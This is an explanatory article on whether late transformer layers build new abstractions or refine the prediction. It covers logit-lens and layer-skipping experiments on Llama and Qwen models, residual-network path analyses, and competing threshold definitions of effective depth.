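# Effective Depth in Transformers: Do Late Layers Build New Abstractions or Refine the Prediction?

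## What do the layers of a transformer do, and what is in dispute?

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. It takes text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The computation runs through a stack of layers that have the same design but different learned weights. The largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 48 layers. Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model often studied in research on depth, has 80.

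Researchers disagree about what a transformer's many layers do. One view is that each layer builds more abstract features from those in the layers below, so the most abstract features appear near the top. Another is that the prediction is largely formed by the middle layers, and the remaining layers make small, nearly independent corrections to it. *Effective depth* is the number of layers doing work that later computation or the prediction depends on, and it may be much smaller than the total number of layers. Measuring it requires access to a model's internal states, so most of the evidence comes from open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) with up to about 70 billion parameters. It is unclear how much of this evidence applies to the largest commercial models.

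### From token to prediction

The first step replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers (1,600 of them in the largest GPT-2). This vector is the starting value of the token's *residual stream*, the running state to which every layer adds its output. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write layer $l$ of the usual design as four steps:

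$$a_l = \text{SelfAttention}_l(\text{Norm}(h_l))$$

$$\hat{h}_l = h_l + a_l$$

$$m_l = \text{MLP}_l(\text{Norm}(\hat{h}_l))$$

$$h_{l+1} = \hat{h}_l + m_l$$

Here $h_l$ is the residual stream as it enters the layer. The attention sublayer takes a normalised copy of the stream, rescaled to a standard size, and produces $a_l$, which the second step adds to the stream. The MLP sublayer, a small feed-forward network, does the same with the updated stream and produces $m_l$. A transformer that normalises only these copies is called a *pre-norm transformer*. The layer's *contribution* is the total it adds to the stream, $a_l + m_l$.

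After the last of the $L$ layers, the model normalises the stream once more and multiplies it by an output matrix $W^{out}$. This gives one score, or logit, per vocabulary token. The softmax function raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and sum to one:

$$y = \text{softmax}(\text{Norm}(h_L)\,W^{out}), \qquad h_L = h_0 + \sum_{l=0}^{L-1}(a_l + m_l)$$

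The sum on the right adds the layers' terms together, but each term can depend on earlier ones, because $a_l$ and $m_l$ are functions of $h_l$, which contains everything the earlier layers added. The equations allow a late layer to depend heavily on an early one or hardly at all, and only experiments on trained models can show which happens.

Normalisation and the MLP work on each token's vector separately. Attention is the only step that moves information between tokens. For each position, it computes a weighted mixture of information from that position and earlier ones, while a mask blocks later ones. In the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of", the stream at the last position starts as the vector for "of", which contains nothing about Rome or amphitheatres, so attention has to bring in everything the model uses there about the Colosseum.

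Attention in layer 61 uses the earlier tokens' streams as they stand on entering that layer. A result that layer 60 writes at "Colosseum" is thus available to later tokens only from layer 61 on, and what the last layer writes reaches them only through the word the model outputs. Some loss of influence on later tokens towards the top of the stack is therefore built into the architecture.

A transformer's layer count limits how many steps it can compute in sequence. Every token passes through every layer once, whether the next word is trivial or the end of a long calculation. A longer prompt adds parallel computation but no more sequential steps. *A First-Principles Theory of Slow Thinking and Active Perception* (2026) states this formally as a bound on computational depth that is set by the layer count and independent of the input's length. *Turbo Connection* (2026) shows that connecting the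 top layer back to the bottom layer at the next token would lengthen the longest path from $L$ steps to $kL$ for a text of $k$ tokens, but the tokens would have to be processed one after another. Chain-of-thought prompting gets a similar effect without changing the network, because the model writes intermediate results as tokens and each new token triggers another pass through the layers.

The survey *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026) concludes that fixed depth sharply limits what a model can do on sequential tasks in a single pass. Where the limit falls for a real model is much less clear. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) cites a theorem by Chen, Peng and Wu that a transformer with $L$ layers cannot compose $L$ functions in sequence whenever $Hdp \leq n^{2^{-4L}}$, where $H$ is the number of attention heads per layer, $d$ their width, $p$ the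 numerical precision in bits, and $n$ a measure of the problem's size. With two layers the exponent is 1/256, so even for $n$ of a billion the right-hand side is about 1.08, while the left-hand side for an ordinary model is in the tens of thousands. The condition is not met, so the theorem proves that a limit exists but does not help locate it for such a model. The stronger claim that the required depth grows in proportion to the number of composed functions is still a conjecture.

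### How researchers look inside

The *logit lens* applies the model's final normalisation and output matrix to an intermediate stream, $\text{Norm}(h_l)W^{out}$. This gives the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing. nostalgebraist introduced it in *interpreting GPT* (2020), a blog post about GPT-2. Suppose the vocabulary has three words, *Rome*, *Paris* and *pizza*. Halfway through the layers, the lens gives them scores of 1, 2 and 0, which softmax turns into 24.5%, 66.5% and 9.0%. After the last layer, the scores are 4, 1 and 0, or 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. The upper layers have changed the top prediction from *Paris* to *Rome*.

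Researchers measure the gap between two such distributions with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_i p_i \ln(p_i/q_i)$, which is zero when $p$ and $q$ are the same. With the final distribution as $p$ and the halfway one as $q$, the example gives 1.10. Swapping them gives 1.59, so KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense.

The lens is not guaranteed to work, because a network could rotate its vectors at every layer and still compute the same function, and the lens would then return nonsense. nostalgebraist points out that in a network of running sums, the easiest thing for a layer to do is leave the vector unchanged, which tends to keep the coordinates roughly the same throughout. But *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reports that for two open models, BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens often ranks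 the *input* token first in more than half the layers. The paper's *tuned lens* adds a small correction for each layer, $\text{Norm}(A_l h_l + b_l)W^{out}$, where the matrix $A_l$ and vector $b_l$ are trained to bring the result as close as possible to the final distribution. It gives much better predictions from intermediate layers. But because the correction is trained to reproduce the final answer, a good prediction shows that the information for the answer is present and does not quite show that the model has already settled on it.

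Neither lens shows what the model uses; finding that out requires an intervention. *Layer skipping* means running the model with one layer's contribution removed, by setting $h_{s+1} = h_s$ for layer $s$, and measuring the change in the output or in later layers' contributions. *Activation patching* means copying an internal state from one run into another to see whether the output changes. In an example from *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), the logit lens at layer 20 on the token "Tower" ranks *France* first and *Paris* third. Copying that state into the Colosseum prompt nonetheless changes the model's answer from *Rome* to *Paris*.

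Interventions can also mislead, because other components may compensate for the one that is disabled. A small change after skipping a layer is therefore weak evidence that the layer was idle. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with two toy circuits. In one, the result requires both A and B, so disrupting either breaks it. In the other, either A or B is enough, so disrupting only one changes nothing, and each looks dispensable although the model needs at least one of them. Real models contain such backups too, and Heimersheim and Nanda cite work in which other components made up for about 70% of the effect of a disabled one.

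The last measure, *cosine similarity*, requires no intervention. It is defined as $x \cdot y / (\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert y\rVert)$, and is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. A positive similarity between a layer's contribution and the residual stream suggests that the layer strengthens features already there. A negative value suggests that it erases them, and a value near zero suggests that it writes something new. The value is harder to interpret when a layer does several of these at once.

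### Three accounts of depth

The idea that deeper layers represent more abstract features predates large language models. In the textbook account of image recognition, early layers respond to edges, middle layers to parts, and late layers to whole objects. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, found a similar order for language. They trained small classifiers, called probes, on the internal vectors of BERT, a Google model trained to fill in masked words, and tested which layers each kind of grammatical information could be recovered from. Parts of speech came first, then phrase structure, then who did what to whom, then which expressions refer to the same thing. This order held on average but not in every sentence. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled "toronto" a city, then switched to an organisation (the sports team)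 once it was clear that Toronto was the thing being smoked. Information about meaning was also spread across nearly all the layers rather than concentrated in the late ones. Tenney and colleagues cautioned that they had studied only one model, and that finding a pattern with a probe does not show how the model uses it.

In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) compare this hierarchical picture, which they call compositional assembly, with two competing explanations. The core of compositional assembly is *composition*, in which a later layer computes something from an earlier layer's result.

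The second account treats the layers as small steps along a smooth path. It models the residual stream as moving continuously, with a velocity $f$ that depends on the stream's current value and the fraction of layers it has passed through. Each layer approximates a short stretch of this movement, $h_{l+1} \approx h_l + \frac{1}{L} f(h_l, l/L)$. Neighbouring layers would then change the stream in nearly the same direction, and adding layers would trace the same curve more accurately.

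In *ensemble averaging*, many layers estimate the same update with different errors, which partly cancel when summed. Let the required update be $u$, and let each of the $L$ layers contribute $(u + \varepsilon_l)/L$, where the errors $\varepsilon_l$ are independent with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. The contributions sum to $u$ plus the average error, which has variance $\sigma^2/L$. Doubling the number of layers therefore halves the expected squared error, even though every layer estimates the same update.

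Liu and colleagues spell out what each account predicts for deeper models. The predictions for removal below follow from the definitions.

| Account | With more layers | With one layer removed |
|---|---|---|
| Composition | The deeper model resembles the shallower one at the same layer numbers, then adds features the shallower one lacks. Simple inputs stop changing early. | Later layers that need the missing result go wrong too, so the damage spreads. |
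| Smooth path | Each step shrinks, and the path stays the same. | Later layers start from a slightly wrong point. The damage is small, and smaller in deeper models. |
| Ensemble averaging | Each contribution shrinks, and more of the error cancels. | The sum falls short by about $1/L$ of the update. It hardly matters which layer is missing. |

The smooth-path and averaging accounts both predict that removing layers does little damage, so removal alone cannot distinguish them. Comparing the directions of neighbouring layers' contributions can help. These should be close to parallel on a smooth path, but only weakly related if independent errors make up most of each contribution. Different accounts may also hold for different parts of the stack. Liu and colleagues conclude that averaging describes most layers best, but they also find that the first and last layers behave differently from those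 in between.

### Mattering and building

Whether late layers matter for the output and whether they create new abstractions are separate questions, though people often conflate them. A layer might raise the probability of *Rome* from 60% to 90% just by amplifying a feature that an earlier layer wrote. Skipping that layer would change the output considerably, even though it created no new abstraction. This is called *refinement*, which means making small changes to an existing prediction without producing a result for later computation to use. Csordás and colleagues argue that the second half of Llama 3.1 70B mostly does refinement, since skipping those layers affects the current prediction but has little effect on the computation at later tokens.

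That inference can fail, though. Suppose a layer near the top combines two facts from lower layers into an answer and writes it to the residual stream, where the output matrix turns it into a high score for the right word. This is composition, but no later layer uses the result, so an experimenter who looks only for effects on later layers would mistake it for refinement. Avoiding this mistake requires examining what the layer takes in as well as what depends on it. Path patching does this by letting a copied state affect a single chosen component instead of everything downstream.

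There is evidence that later layers build on earlier ones. *Talking Heads*, a study of two language models, traces features that some layers write into small subspaces of the residual stream and that later layers use. It is less clear whether models use more layers when a problem needs more steps. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* reports limited evidence that they do in pretrained models, and clearer evidence after fine-tuning on the task.

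## How much do late layers contribute, and what depends on them?

The claim that late layers mostly refine a prediction rests largely on experiments by Csordás and colleagues. They ran most of them on Llama 3.1 70B, with ten random examples from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems with worked solutions. They chose maths because earlier studies had found that removing or reordering layers harms language models' performance much more on maths than on most other tasks. Solving a word problem usually means using one intermediate result to get the next, so if late layers build on one another in any task, they should do so in this one.

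Csordás and colleagues repeated the main measurements on two other sizes of Llama 3.1 (8 and 405 billion parameters) and on three models from Alibaba's Qwen 3 family. In the version they published at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, they added OLMo 2, a family from the Allen Institute for AI, and reached the same conclusions. The results below are for Llama 3.1 70B unless the text names another model.

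### How large each contribution is

The simplest measure compares the length of what a layer adds with the length of the residual stream at that point. For a whole layer, its attention sublayer and its MLP sublayer, the ratios are

$$\frac{\lVert a_l+m_l\rVert}{\lVert h_l\rVert}, \qquad \frac{\lVert a_l\rVert}{\lVert h_l\rVert}, \qquad \frac{\lVert m_l\rVert}{\lVert h_l+a_l\rVert}$$

where the double bars denote a vector's length. The ratio matters more than the raw length because normalisation keeps the stream's direction and discards its length. Adding a perpendicular vector of length 10 to a stream of length 100 turns the stream by 5.7 degrees. Adding the same vector to a stream of length 400 turns it by only 1.4 degrees.

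The average ratio is fairly steady through the first half of the layers. It drops sharply around the middle, most of all for attention, and rises again only in the last few layers. Some decline would occur even in an untrained network, because its sublayers all add vectors of about the same length to a growing residual stream, but that decline would be gradual.

A layer with a small ratio can still have a large effect on the prediction, because much of the stream's length can lie in directions that don't separate one candidate word from another. Suppose the stream is (100, 1), where the first number raises the scores of *Rome* and *Paris* equally and only the second favours *Rome*. A layer that adds (0, 2) contributes about 2% of the stream's length but triples the part that decides between the two words. Csordás and colleagues found that the streams entering neighbouring layers have a cosine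 similarity close to 1 almost everywhere. They attribute this to a known tendency of transformers to keep their internal vectors within a narrow range of directions, so they compared the stream with each layer's contribution, which varies much more.

### Strengthening and erasing

The next measure is the cosine similarity between a layer's contribution and the residual stream, $\cos(a_l+m_l,\, h_l)$. It is near zero in the first layer, which Csordás and colleagues take as a sign that the layer is mainly bringing in context from neighbouring tokens. It is then mostly positive for a stretch of layers and largely negative for the rest of the first half, which suggests that those later layers are erasing features. Around the middle it turns positive quite suddenly, at about the same depth as the drop in relative size.

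If a layer added a vector exactly parallel to the stream, the stream would get longer without changing direction, and the next normalisation would remove the extra length. Later layers would receive the same input as if the layer had added nothing. A positive cosine therefore matters only if the layer strengthens some features more than others, and the cosine does not show which ones.

Csordás and colleagues give two further reasons for caution. The first is superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have dimensions, in directions that overlap slightly. Suppose two features have directions with a cosine similarity of 0.2. A layer that writes the second feature into a stream containing only the first will have a cosine similarity of 0.2 with the stream, although it hasn't strengthened the first feature. The second reason is that a layer can do several things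 in one update. A contribution with a component of −1 along the stream and 3 in a new, orthogonal direction has a cosine similarity of −0.32. It counts as erasure by the rule above, although most of what it writes is new. The sign change is good evidence that the layers start doing something different near the middle, but weak evidence about what they do there.

### What skipping a layer changes

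To find out which layers depend on which, Csordás and colleagues ran each prompt twice, once normally and once with a layer $s$ skipped. For every later layer $l$ they then computed the relative change in its contribution:

$$\frac{\lVert (h_{l+1}-h_l)-(\bar h_{l+1}-\bar h_l)\rVert}{\lVert h_{l+1}-h_l\rVert}$$

The bars over $h$ mark the run with the skipped layer. If a later layer's contribution goes from (3, 4) to (3, 3), the change is 1/5, or 0.2. A value of 1 means the change is as large as the original contribution. The published plots stop at 1, so they do not distinguish large effects from very large ones. For each pair of layers, Csordás and colleagues kept the largest value across all token positions and prompts. They reasoned that a late layer might be needed only rarely, when a problem calls for deep computation, and an average would hide this.

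They measured the effect on the model's output as $\lVert y-\bar y\rVert$, the straight-line distance between the two sets of probabilities. In the earlier example with *Rome*, *Paris* and *pizza*, the distance between the final and halfway probabilities is 0.93, out of a maximum of about 1.41. They chose this measure over KL divergence because it made the plots clearer. The distance changes when probability shifts among likely words, but barely changes when it shifts among unlikely ones.

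Skipping a layer in the first half of the model changes the contributions of later layers considerably, while skipping one in the second half changes them much less. But late layers matter about as much as early ones for the output. Csordás and colleagues' main argument is that late layers therefore make important but mostly independent adjustments to the prediction. If these layers did nothing, skipping them would not change the prediction, and if each built on the one before, skipping one would disrupt those after it.

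Even with such independence, a late layer could combine two earlier results into an answer. But the independence is evidence against longer chains within the second half, in which layer 50 produces something that layer 60 needs in order to produce something for layer 70. Csordás and colleagues point out that if late layers work independently, everything they need must be in the residual stream at the same time. They suggest that the stream's width may then be an important bottleneck.

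The skipping result partly depends on the result about size. If a layer supplies 3% of the stream's length, removing it changes the next layer's input by roughly 3%, and a layer that responds smoothly will change its own contribution by a similar proportion. The skipped layer's small relative size therefore explains part of its weak influence on later layers. However, the size ratio alone would not have predicted the large effect on the output.

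That effect might also exaggerate the importance of late layers. When an early layer is skipped, dozens of later layers can partly make up for it, but a late layer has few layers above it to do so, and the last has none. Equal damage to the output therefore need not mean that the layers did equally important work. Single-layer skips can also miss real dependence on late layers, because other late layers can act as backups. Skipping a whole block of late layers would be a better test of whether anything above depends on them.

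### What reaches later tokens

The effect of skipping a layer, measured over all tokens, includes changes at the token where the layer was skipped. Csordás and colleagues wanted to know whether late layers also produce results that the model uses at later tokens. For example, if a problem mentions "3 boxes of 12 pens", a layer might compute 36 at the word "pens" and leave it in that token's residual stream, where attention at later tokens could read it.

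They chose a random position in the text, skipped a layer at that position and all earlier positions, and measured changes only at the positions after it. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model had almost no effect on what later layers contributed at those positions, except for a few special layers at the very top. Skipping second-half layers also changed later predictions much less than skipping first-half layers did. The authors interpret this to mean that late layers adjust the next-word prediction at their own position rather than compute results for later positions to reuse.

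That last description holds only for the model's internal states. Both runs use the same fixed text, so later tokens stay the same even when skipping a late layer would have led the model to choose a different word. When a model writes out its own solution, a late layer that changes its choice from 35 to 36 affects every later step. The experiment deliberately excludes this effect, so its result does not mean that late layers are unimportant for long answers.

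A more local version of the test shows that the general method can detect layers that build on each other. Csordás and colleagues subtracted one layer's contribution from the input of a later layer, without letting the change spread through the layers in between. Certain pairs of layers stood out clearly, including some that were far apart. Only a few pairs strongly affected later tokens. The researchers compare these pairs to induction heads, attention mechanisms spanning more than one layer that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it.

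### Results in other models

The cosine similarities look much the same in all the Llama and Qwen models tested. The other measures vary more.

| Model | Relative size of contributions | Effect on later tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 70B and 405B | Sharp drop near the middle, rise in the last few layers | Weak in the second half |
| Qwen 3 8B and 14B | Late layers hold up better than in Llama, especially in the 14B model | Weak in the second half, but with less contrast |
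| Qwen 3 32B | All layers contribute, the early ones less than the late ones | Weak in the late layers; early layers also build little on one another |

Training Llama 3.1 70B to follow instructions makes all its layers somewhat more important for later predictions, but the large gap between the two halves remains. The 405-billion-parameter model, much larger than most models in this literature, shows the same pattern as the smaller Llamas, which is some evidence that the pattern persists with scale, though only within one family.

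Qwen 3 32B is an exception. Its early layers seem to accumulate information at each token without using what other early layers computed at previous tokens. The model starts integrating information across tokens only around layer 40 of 64, and from there on nearly everything computed earlier seems to matter. A single layer moves most of the features from earlier layers to later tokens. The division into a first half that builds and a second half that refines does not fit this model, even though its late layers also have little effect on later tokens.

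### Does the architecture explain the drop?

The future-token test has a built-in limit, because a layer's output at one token can reach later tokens only through attention in the layers above it. In an 80-layer model, layer 20 has 60 layers above it, layer 60 has 20, and layer 80 has none. Late layers would therefore have less influence on later tokens even if every layer's output were equally useful.

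This explains a gradual decline better than a sharp one. Layer 35 has 45 layers above it and layer 45 has 35, about 22% fewer, with no abrupt change at the middle of the stack. The number of indirect routes, in which a layer affects a later one through layers in between, falls faster, but also gradually. The plots cap values at 1, which flattens the highest values and could make a smooth decline look more like a step. The cap could not push the values for late layers close to zero.

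Another way around the problem is to compare effects on individual later layers, such as the effect of layer 20 on layer 30 and that of layer 50 on layer 60. Both pairs have a direct route through the upper layer's attention and the same number of layers in between for indirect routes, so any large difference between them has to come from training rather than the architecture. An average over all later layers would be a less fair comparison, because a disturbance from an early layer has more layers in which to grow. The paper's depth score uses such an average. The limit also affects the results for later *predictions* more, because anything that reaches them has to pass through the remaining layers.

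Several observations suggest that the number of layers above a layer does not determine how much it affects later tokens. In Llama 3.1 70B, a few layers near the top affect later tokens more than the layers below them do, although they have almost no layers above them. The early layers of Qwen 3 32B have the most layers above them but barely influence one another across tokens. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) provides more evidence by applying the same tests to protein language models, which are trained on sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, much as language models are trained on text. Some work from left to right, while others fill in hidden amino acids using the context on both sides. For the second kind, the researchers measured the effect on hidden positions where they had not skipped the layer.

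Late layers were weak in these models too. But all the models that fill in hidden amino acids also had a second weak region among the early layers, which have the most layers above them. In one of these models, ESM3, the boundary of the late region was also less sharp. In ESM2, the contrast between early and late layers was visible at 35 million parameters and became clear from 150 million upwards. If the effect depended only on the share of layers still above, it should look much the same in small and large models.

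The change in attention may better explain the sharp drop. In Llama 3.1 70B, attention's contributions shrink most at the middle of the network. If the upper layers bring in little from other positions, hardly anything a late layer writes can reach later tokens, whatever it contains. The architecture does not force this, so the model would have learned it. The future-token test would then show only that the model makes little use of late results at later tokens, and those results might still be usable if attention picked them up.

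The all-token test does not depend on attention in this way, because at any position the residual stream carries layer 50's output directly to layer 60 without moving it between tokens. Late layers have little influence on one another in this test too, so its result is the stronger evidence that they work independently. Running both tests on an untrained copy of the network would help show how much of either pattern comes from the architecture alone.

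### Ten prompts and the largest effect

Taking the largest value over all positions makes one half of the argument, that late layers matter for the output, easier to support and the other half harder. Suppose the ten examples contain 1,500 tokens, and skipping a certain layer greatly changes the prediction at one token in a thousand. The chance that the sample includes at least one such token is $1-0.999^{1500}$, or about 78%. On a plot of maximum effects, that layer could look as important as one that ruins every prediction when skipped.

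Average results look different. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted layers and swapped neighbouring ones, and the models kept 72–95% of their original prediction accuracy without retraining. This is compatible with the maxima that Csordás and colleagues report, because a layer can be decisive for a few tokens and make little difference to most. The maxima don't show how often each layer matters, so "equally important for the output" should be taken to mean only that early and late layers have similar maximum effects.

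The maximum is a stricter test than the average of whether late layers barely affect later tokens, because a small average could still include a few large effects. But the sample has only ten problems. If late layers passed on a reusable result in one problem out of a hundred, ten random problems would include such a case only about 10% of the time. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a mechanism that the model uses on most maths problems, but it cannot rule out one that it uses rarely.

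Ten grade-school problems also cover only one kind of task. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) concludes that the use of depth varies greatly with context and that researchers need to account for the task, the metric and the model. On puzzles about family relationships, *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* found that models generally use more layers to integrate information across tokens as the chain of relationships gets longer. The point at which information stops moving between tokens, near layer 40 on GSM8K, may therefore come later on problems with longer chains.

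## What does "effective depth" mean as a number?

Researchers often report effective depth as a single number, such as 31 layers out of 48, but they measure different things to get it. The number can be the length of the longest chain of steps in which each depends on the one before, or the number of layers crossed by the paths that carry most of the signal. It can also be the layer where contributions switch from erasing features to strengthening them, the layer where the logit lens can decode the prediction, or the number of layers the model cannot do without.

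These quantities can differ even in a very simple network. For example, a 12-layer model without normalisation might choose between *Rome* and *Paris*, which start with scores of 0 and 3.5. Layer 1 detects the Colosseum, layer 2 retrieves its city, and layer 3 uses the city to raise *Rome*'s score to 1. Layers 4 to 6 add nothing, and layers 7 to 12 each read layer 3's output and add another 1 to *Rome*'s score.

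The longest chain has four steps: layers 1, 2 and 3, then any one of the last six. The strengthening starts at layer 7. The answer becomes readable at layer 9, where *Rome* overtakes *Paris*. The model needs six layers to get the answer right: the first three and any three of the last six. Its effective depth is therefore 4, 6, 7 or 9, depending on the definition.

### The length of the paths

The idea that a deep network can behave like a shallow one comes from research on image recognition. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, studied image classifiers that keep a running sum, as transformers do. Block $i$ computes $y_i = y_{i-1} + f_i(y_{i-1})$, so a signal can go through the block or around it. Two options at each of $n$ blocks make $2^n$ paths from input to output. With two blocks,

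$$y_2 = y_0 + f_1(y_0) + f_2\big(y_0 + f_1(y_0)\big)$$

If $f_2$ is linear, the last term splits into $f_2(y_0) + f_2(f_1(y_0))$. That makes four paths: one that skips both blocks, one through each block alone, and one through both. With $n$ blocks, $\binom{n}{k}$ paths go through exactly $k$ of them. Path lengths therefore follow the same binomial distribution as the number of heads in $n$ fair coin tosses, and the average path goes through half the blocks.

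Veit and colleagues trained their main network, which had 110 layers grouped into 54 blocks, on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled photographs. More than 95% of the network's paths cross between 19 and 35 blocks. To find out which paths matter in training, they measured the gradient, the signal sent backwards through the network to adjust its weights. They sent it back through $k$ randomly chosen blocks and around all the others, recorded how much arrived at the input, and repeated this 1,000 times for each $k$. The gradient shrank roughly exponentially with the number of blocks crossed. They then multiplied the average gradient for each path length by the number of paths of that length, and found that almost all the gradient came from paths of 5 to 17 blocks, which make up 0.45% of all paths.

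Such a range arises if each block passes on a fraction $r$ of the gradient, so that paths of length $k$ together carry an amount proportional to $\binom{54}{k} r^k$. With $r = 1$, the average path length, weighted by this amount, is 27 blocks. With $r = 0.26$, it is about 11, and nearly all of the total comes from paths of 5 to 17 blocks, close to what Veit and colleagues measured. Effective path length therefore depends on how strongly each block acts on the signal as well as on the number of blocks.

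As a check, they trained a new network with only 23 randomly chosen blocks active in each training step, so that its paths averaged 11.5 blocks. Its error rate was 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for the full network, a difference that was not statistically significant. This kind of network evidently doesn't need long paths for training. The trained network may still use them when it classifies a picture, because a path with a weak gradient can still carry information forward.

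Deleting blocks removes a larger fraction of long paths than of short ones. Deleting $d$ of the $n$ blocks leaves a fraction $\binom{n-d}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$ of the paths of length $k$. Deleting 10 of the 54 leaves 34% of the 5-block paths, 8% of the 11-block paths and 0.04% of the 27-block paths. A network that relies on short paths should therefore tolerate losing a few blocks better than one that relies on long paths.

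### What happens when the blocks are not linear

One of the paper's NIPS reviewers (2016) identified a weakness in the count of $2^n$ paths. The split into separate paths is exact only for linear blocks, and real blocks are nonlinear. Suppose $y_0 = 1$, $f_1(1) = 1$ and $f_2(x) = x^2$. The second block adds $f_2(2) = 4$, but its two paths taken separately add only $f_2(1) + f_2(1) = 2$. The difference arises because the block squares the sum of its inputs, not each input separately. Another reviewer noted that a three-block network is at best a combination of four terms, the input and one contribution per block, but that the *gradient* is a sum over exponentially many paths. By the chain rule, the gradient is a product of factors $(1 + f_i')$, which expands exactly into that sum. Veit and colleagues' gradient measurements are therefore better justified than their description of the network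 as a collection of shallow ones.

Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*, worked out what replaces the path count in the nonlinear case. They multiply each block's contribution by a constant $\lambda$ and expand the result in powers of $\lambda$:

$$R(z) = z + \lambda\sum_{i} F_i(z) + \lambda^2 \sum_{i<j} F_j'(z)\,F_i(z) + O(\lambda^3)$$

The first sum contains what each block would add if it saw only the original input $z$. The second contains, for every pair of blocks, how much the earlier block's contribution changes the later block's output. The first sum is what earlier sections called independent work, and everything after it is composition. With the numbers above and $\lambda = 1$, the true output of 6 is the sum of 1 from the input, 2 from independent work, 2 from the pair term and 1 from a higher-order term.

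The number of terms of order $k$ is at least $\binom{n}{k}$, so without scaling or normalisation the output can grow too large as the network gets deeper. Dherin and Munn found that $\lambda = 1/n$ prevents this but makes the high-order terms very small, roughly in proportion to $1/k!$. Setting $\lambda = 1/\sqrt{n}$ leaves them much larger. In networks with 1,000 layers and no normalisation, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 81.5% with $1/n$ and 86.8% with $1/\sqrt{n}$. They suggest that $1/n$ may suppress the interactions between blocks too much. This is plausible, but the scale also affects how easily a network trains, so the gap is only weak evidence that long interactions are useful. They tested only image networks and left transformers to future work.

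Dherin and Munn also present their formula as confirmation that residual networks are ensembles, in which adding depth means adding members. The formula gives the number of terms but doesn't show that they estimate the same thing, which ensemble averaging requires. Dherin and Munn also acknowledge that the terms share weights.

*Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) provides more direct evidence that a long chain can be unnecessary. It puts several residual functions side by side in each block. One such network with 14 layers had an error rate of 6.42% on CIFAR-10, against 6.37% for a 110-layer network with the same number of parameters. At 8 layers the error rose to 7.37%, so the task seems to need some minimum depth.

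### Path lengths in language models

In language models, researchers can trace paths between individual features, but the path lengths they find depend on the tool. *Circuit Tracing* replaced the MLP sublayers of an 18-layer language model with a *cross-layer transcoder*, a trained substitute built from more interpretable features, each of which can write directly to all the layers above it. For the same underlying model, the average path from input to output had 3.7 steps with a separate transcoder for each layer and 2.3 with the cross-layer version.

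The shorter paths may be simpler descriptions of the same computation, or they may be wrong. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested this on a toy model that computes logical functions by a known route. The cross-layer transcoder could rewrite a circuit of several steps as a sum of one-step circuits, which matched the model's behaviour but did not show how the model produced it. Common training penalties that favour using few features encouraged this rewriting. The evidence that it also happens in real language models is preliminary, but it is enough to make a short measured path poor evidence of a shallow computation.

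### Three thresholds and one model

Most figures for the effective depth of language models come from choosing a curve, such as cosine similarity by layer, and reporting where it crosses a threshold. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, turned measurements by Csordás and colleagues into numbers in three ways:

- the layer where the cosine similarity between contributions and the residual stream, averaged over the whole layer, its attention and its MLP, goes from negative to positive
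- the layer where the KL divergence between the logit lens's distribution and the final one falls below half its highest value
- the layer where the overlap between the lens's five most likely tokens and the final five first exceeds 0.3

They number layers from zero, so they add one before dividing by the total to get the effective depth ratio. For Qwen2.5-14B, which has 48 layers, the results on GSM8K are:

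| Definition | Effective depth | Ratio | Layers left above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine turns positive | 30 | 0.65 | 17 |
| KL below half its maximum | 40 | 0.85 | 7 |
| Top-five overlap above 0.3 | 45 | 0.96 | 2 |

About a third of the model's layers only refine the prediction by the first definition, but hardly any do by the last. Hu and colleagues conclude that models underuse their depth, but only the cosine figure gives that claim much support, and a change of sign in the cosine is weak evidence about what a layer does. They also use the ratios to compare models of different sizes and tasks of different difficulty. These comparisons can be informative even when the absolute level is arbitrary, as long as each one uses a single definition.

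The two logit-lens thresholds are also less demanding than they may seem. When the final distribution puts nearly all its probability on one token, the KL divergence is about $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability the lens gives that token. If the divergence falls from a maximum of 12 to half that, $q$ rises only from 0.0006% to 0.25%. An overlap of 0.3 means that only one and a half of the five tokens match on average. In Qwen2.5-14B, the overlap doesn't reach even that level until three layers from the top.

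A threshold can also give an implausible result. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a 28-layer model that DeepSeek trained to imitate a larger model's long written reasoning, the KL definition puts the effective depth on GSM8K at layer 1, a ratio of 0.07. On the same problems, the cosine definition gives layer 16 and the overlap definition layer 23. On two other sets of questions, the KL definition gives layers 20 and 24. An unusually high value at the bottom of the model could cause the layer 1 result by raising the maximum so much that the next layer falls below half of it. The cosine definition gives a milder outlier for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with layer 11 on GSM8K and layer 16 on the other two sets. Hu and colleagues concede that their metrics "exhibit some instability", particularly the two based on the logit lens.

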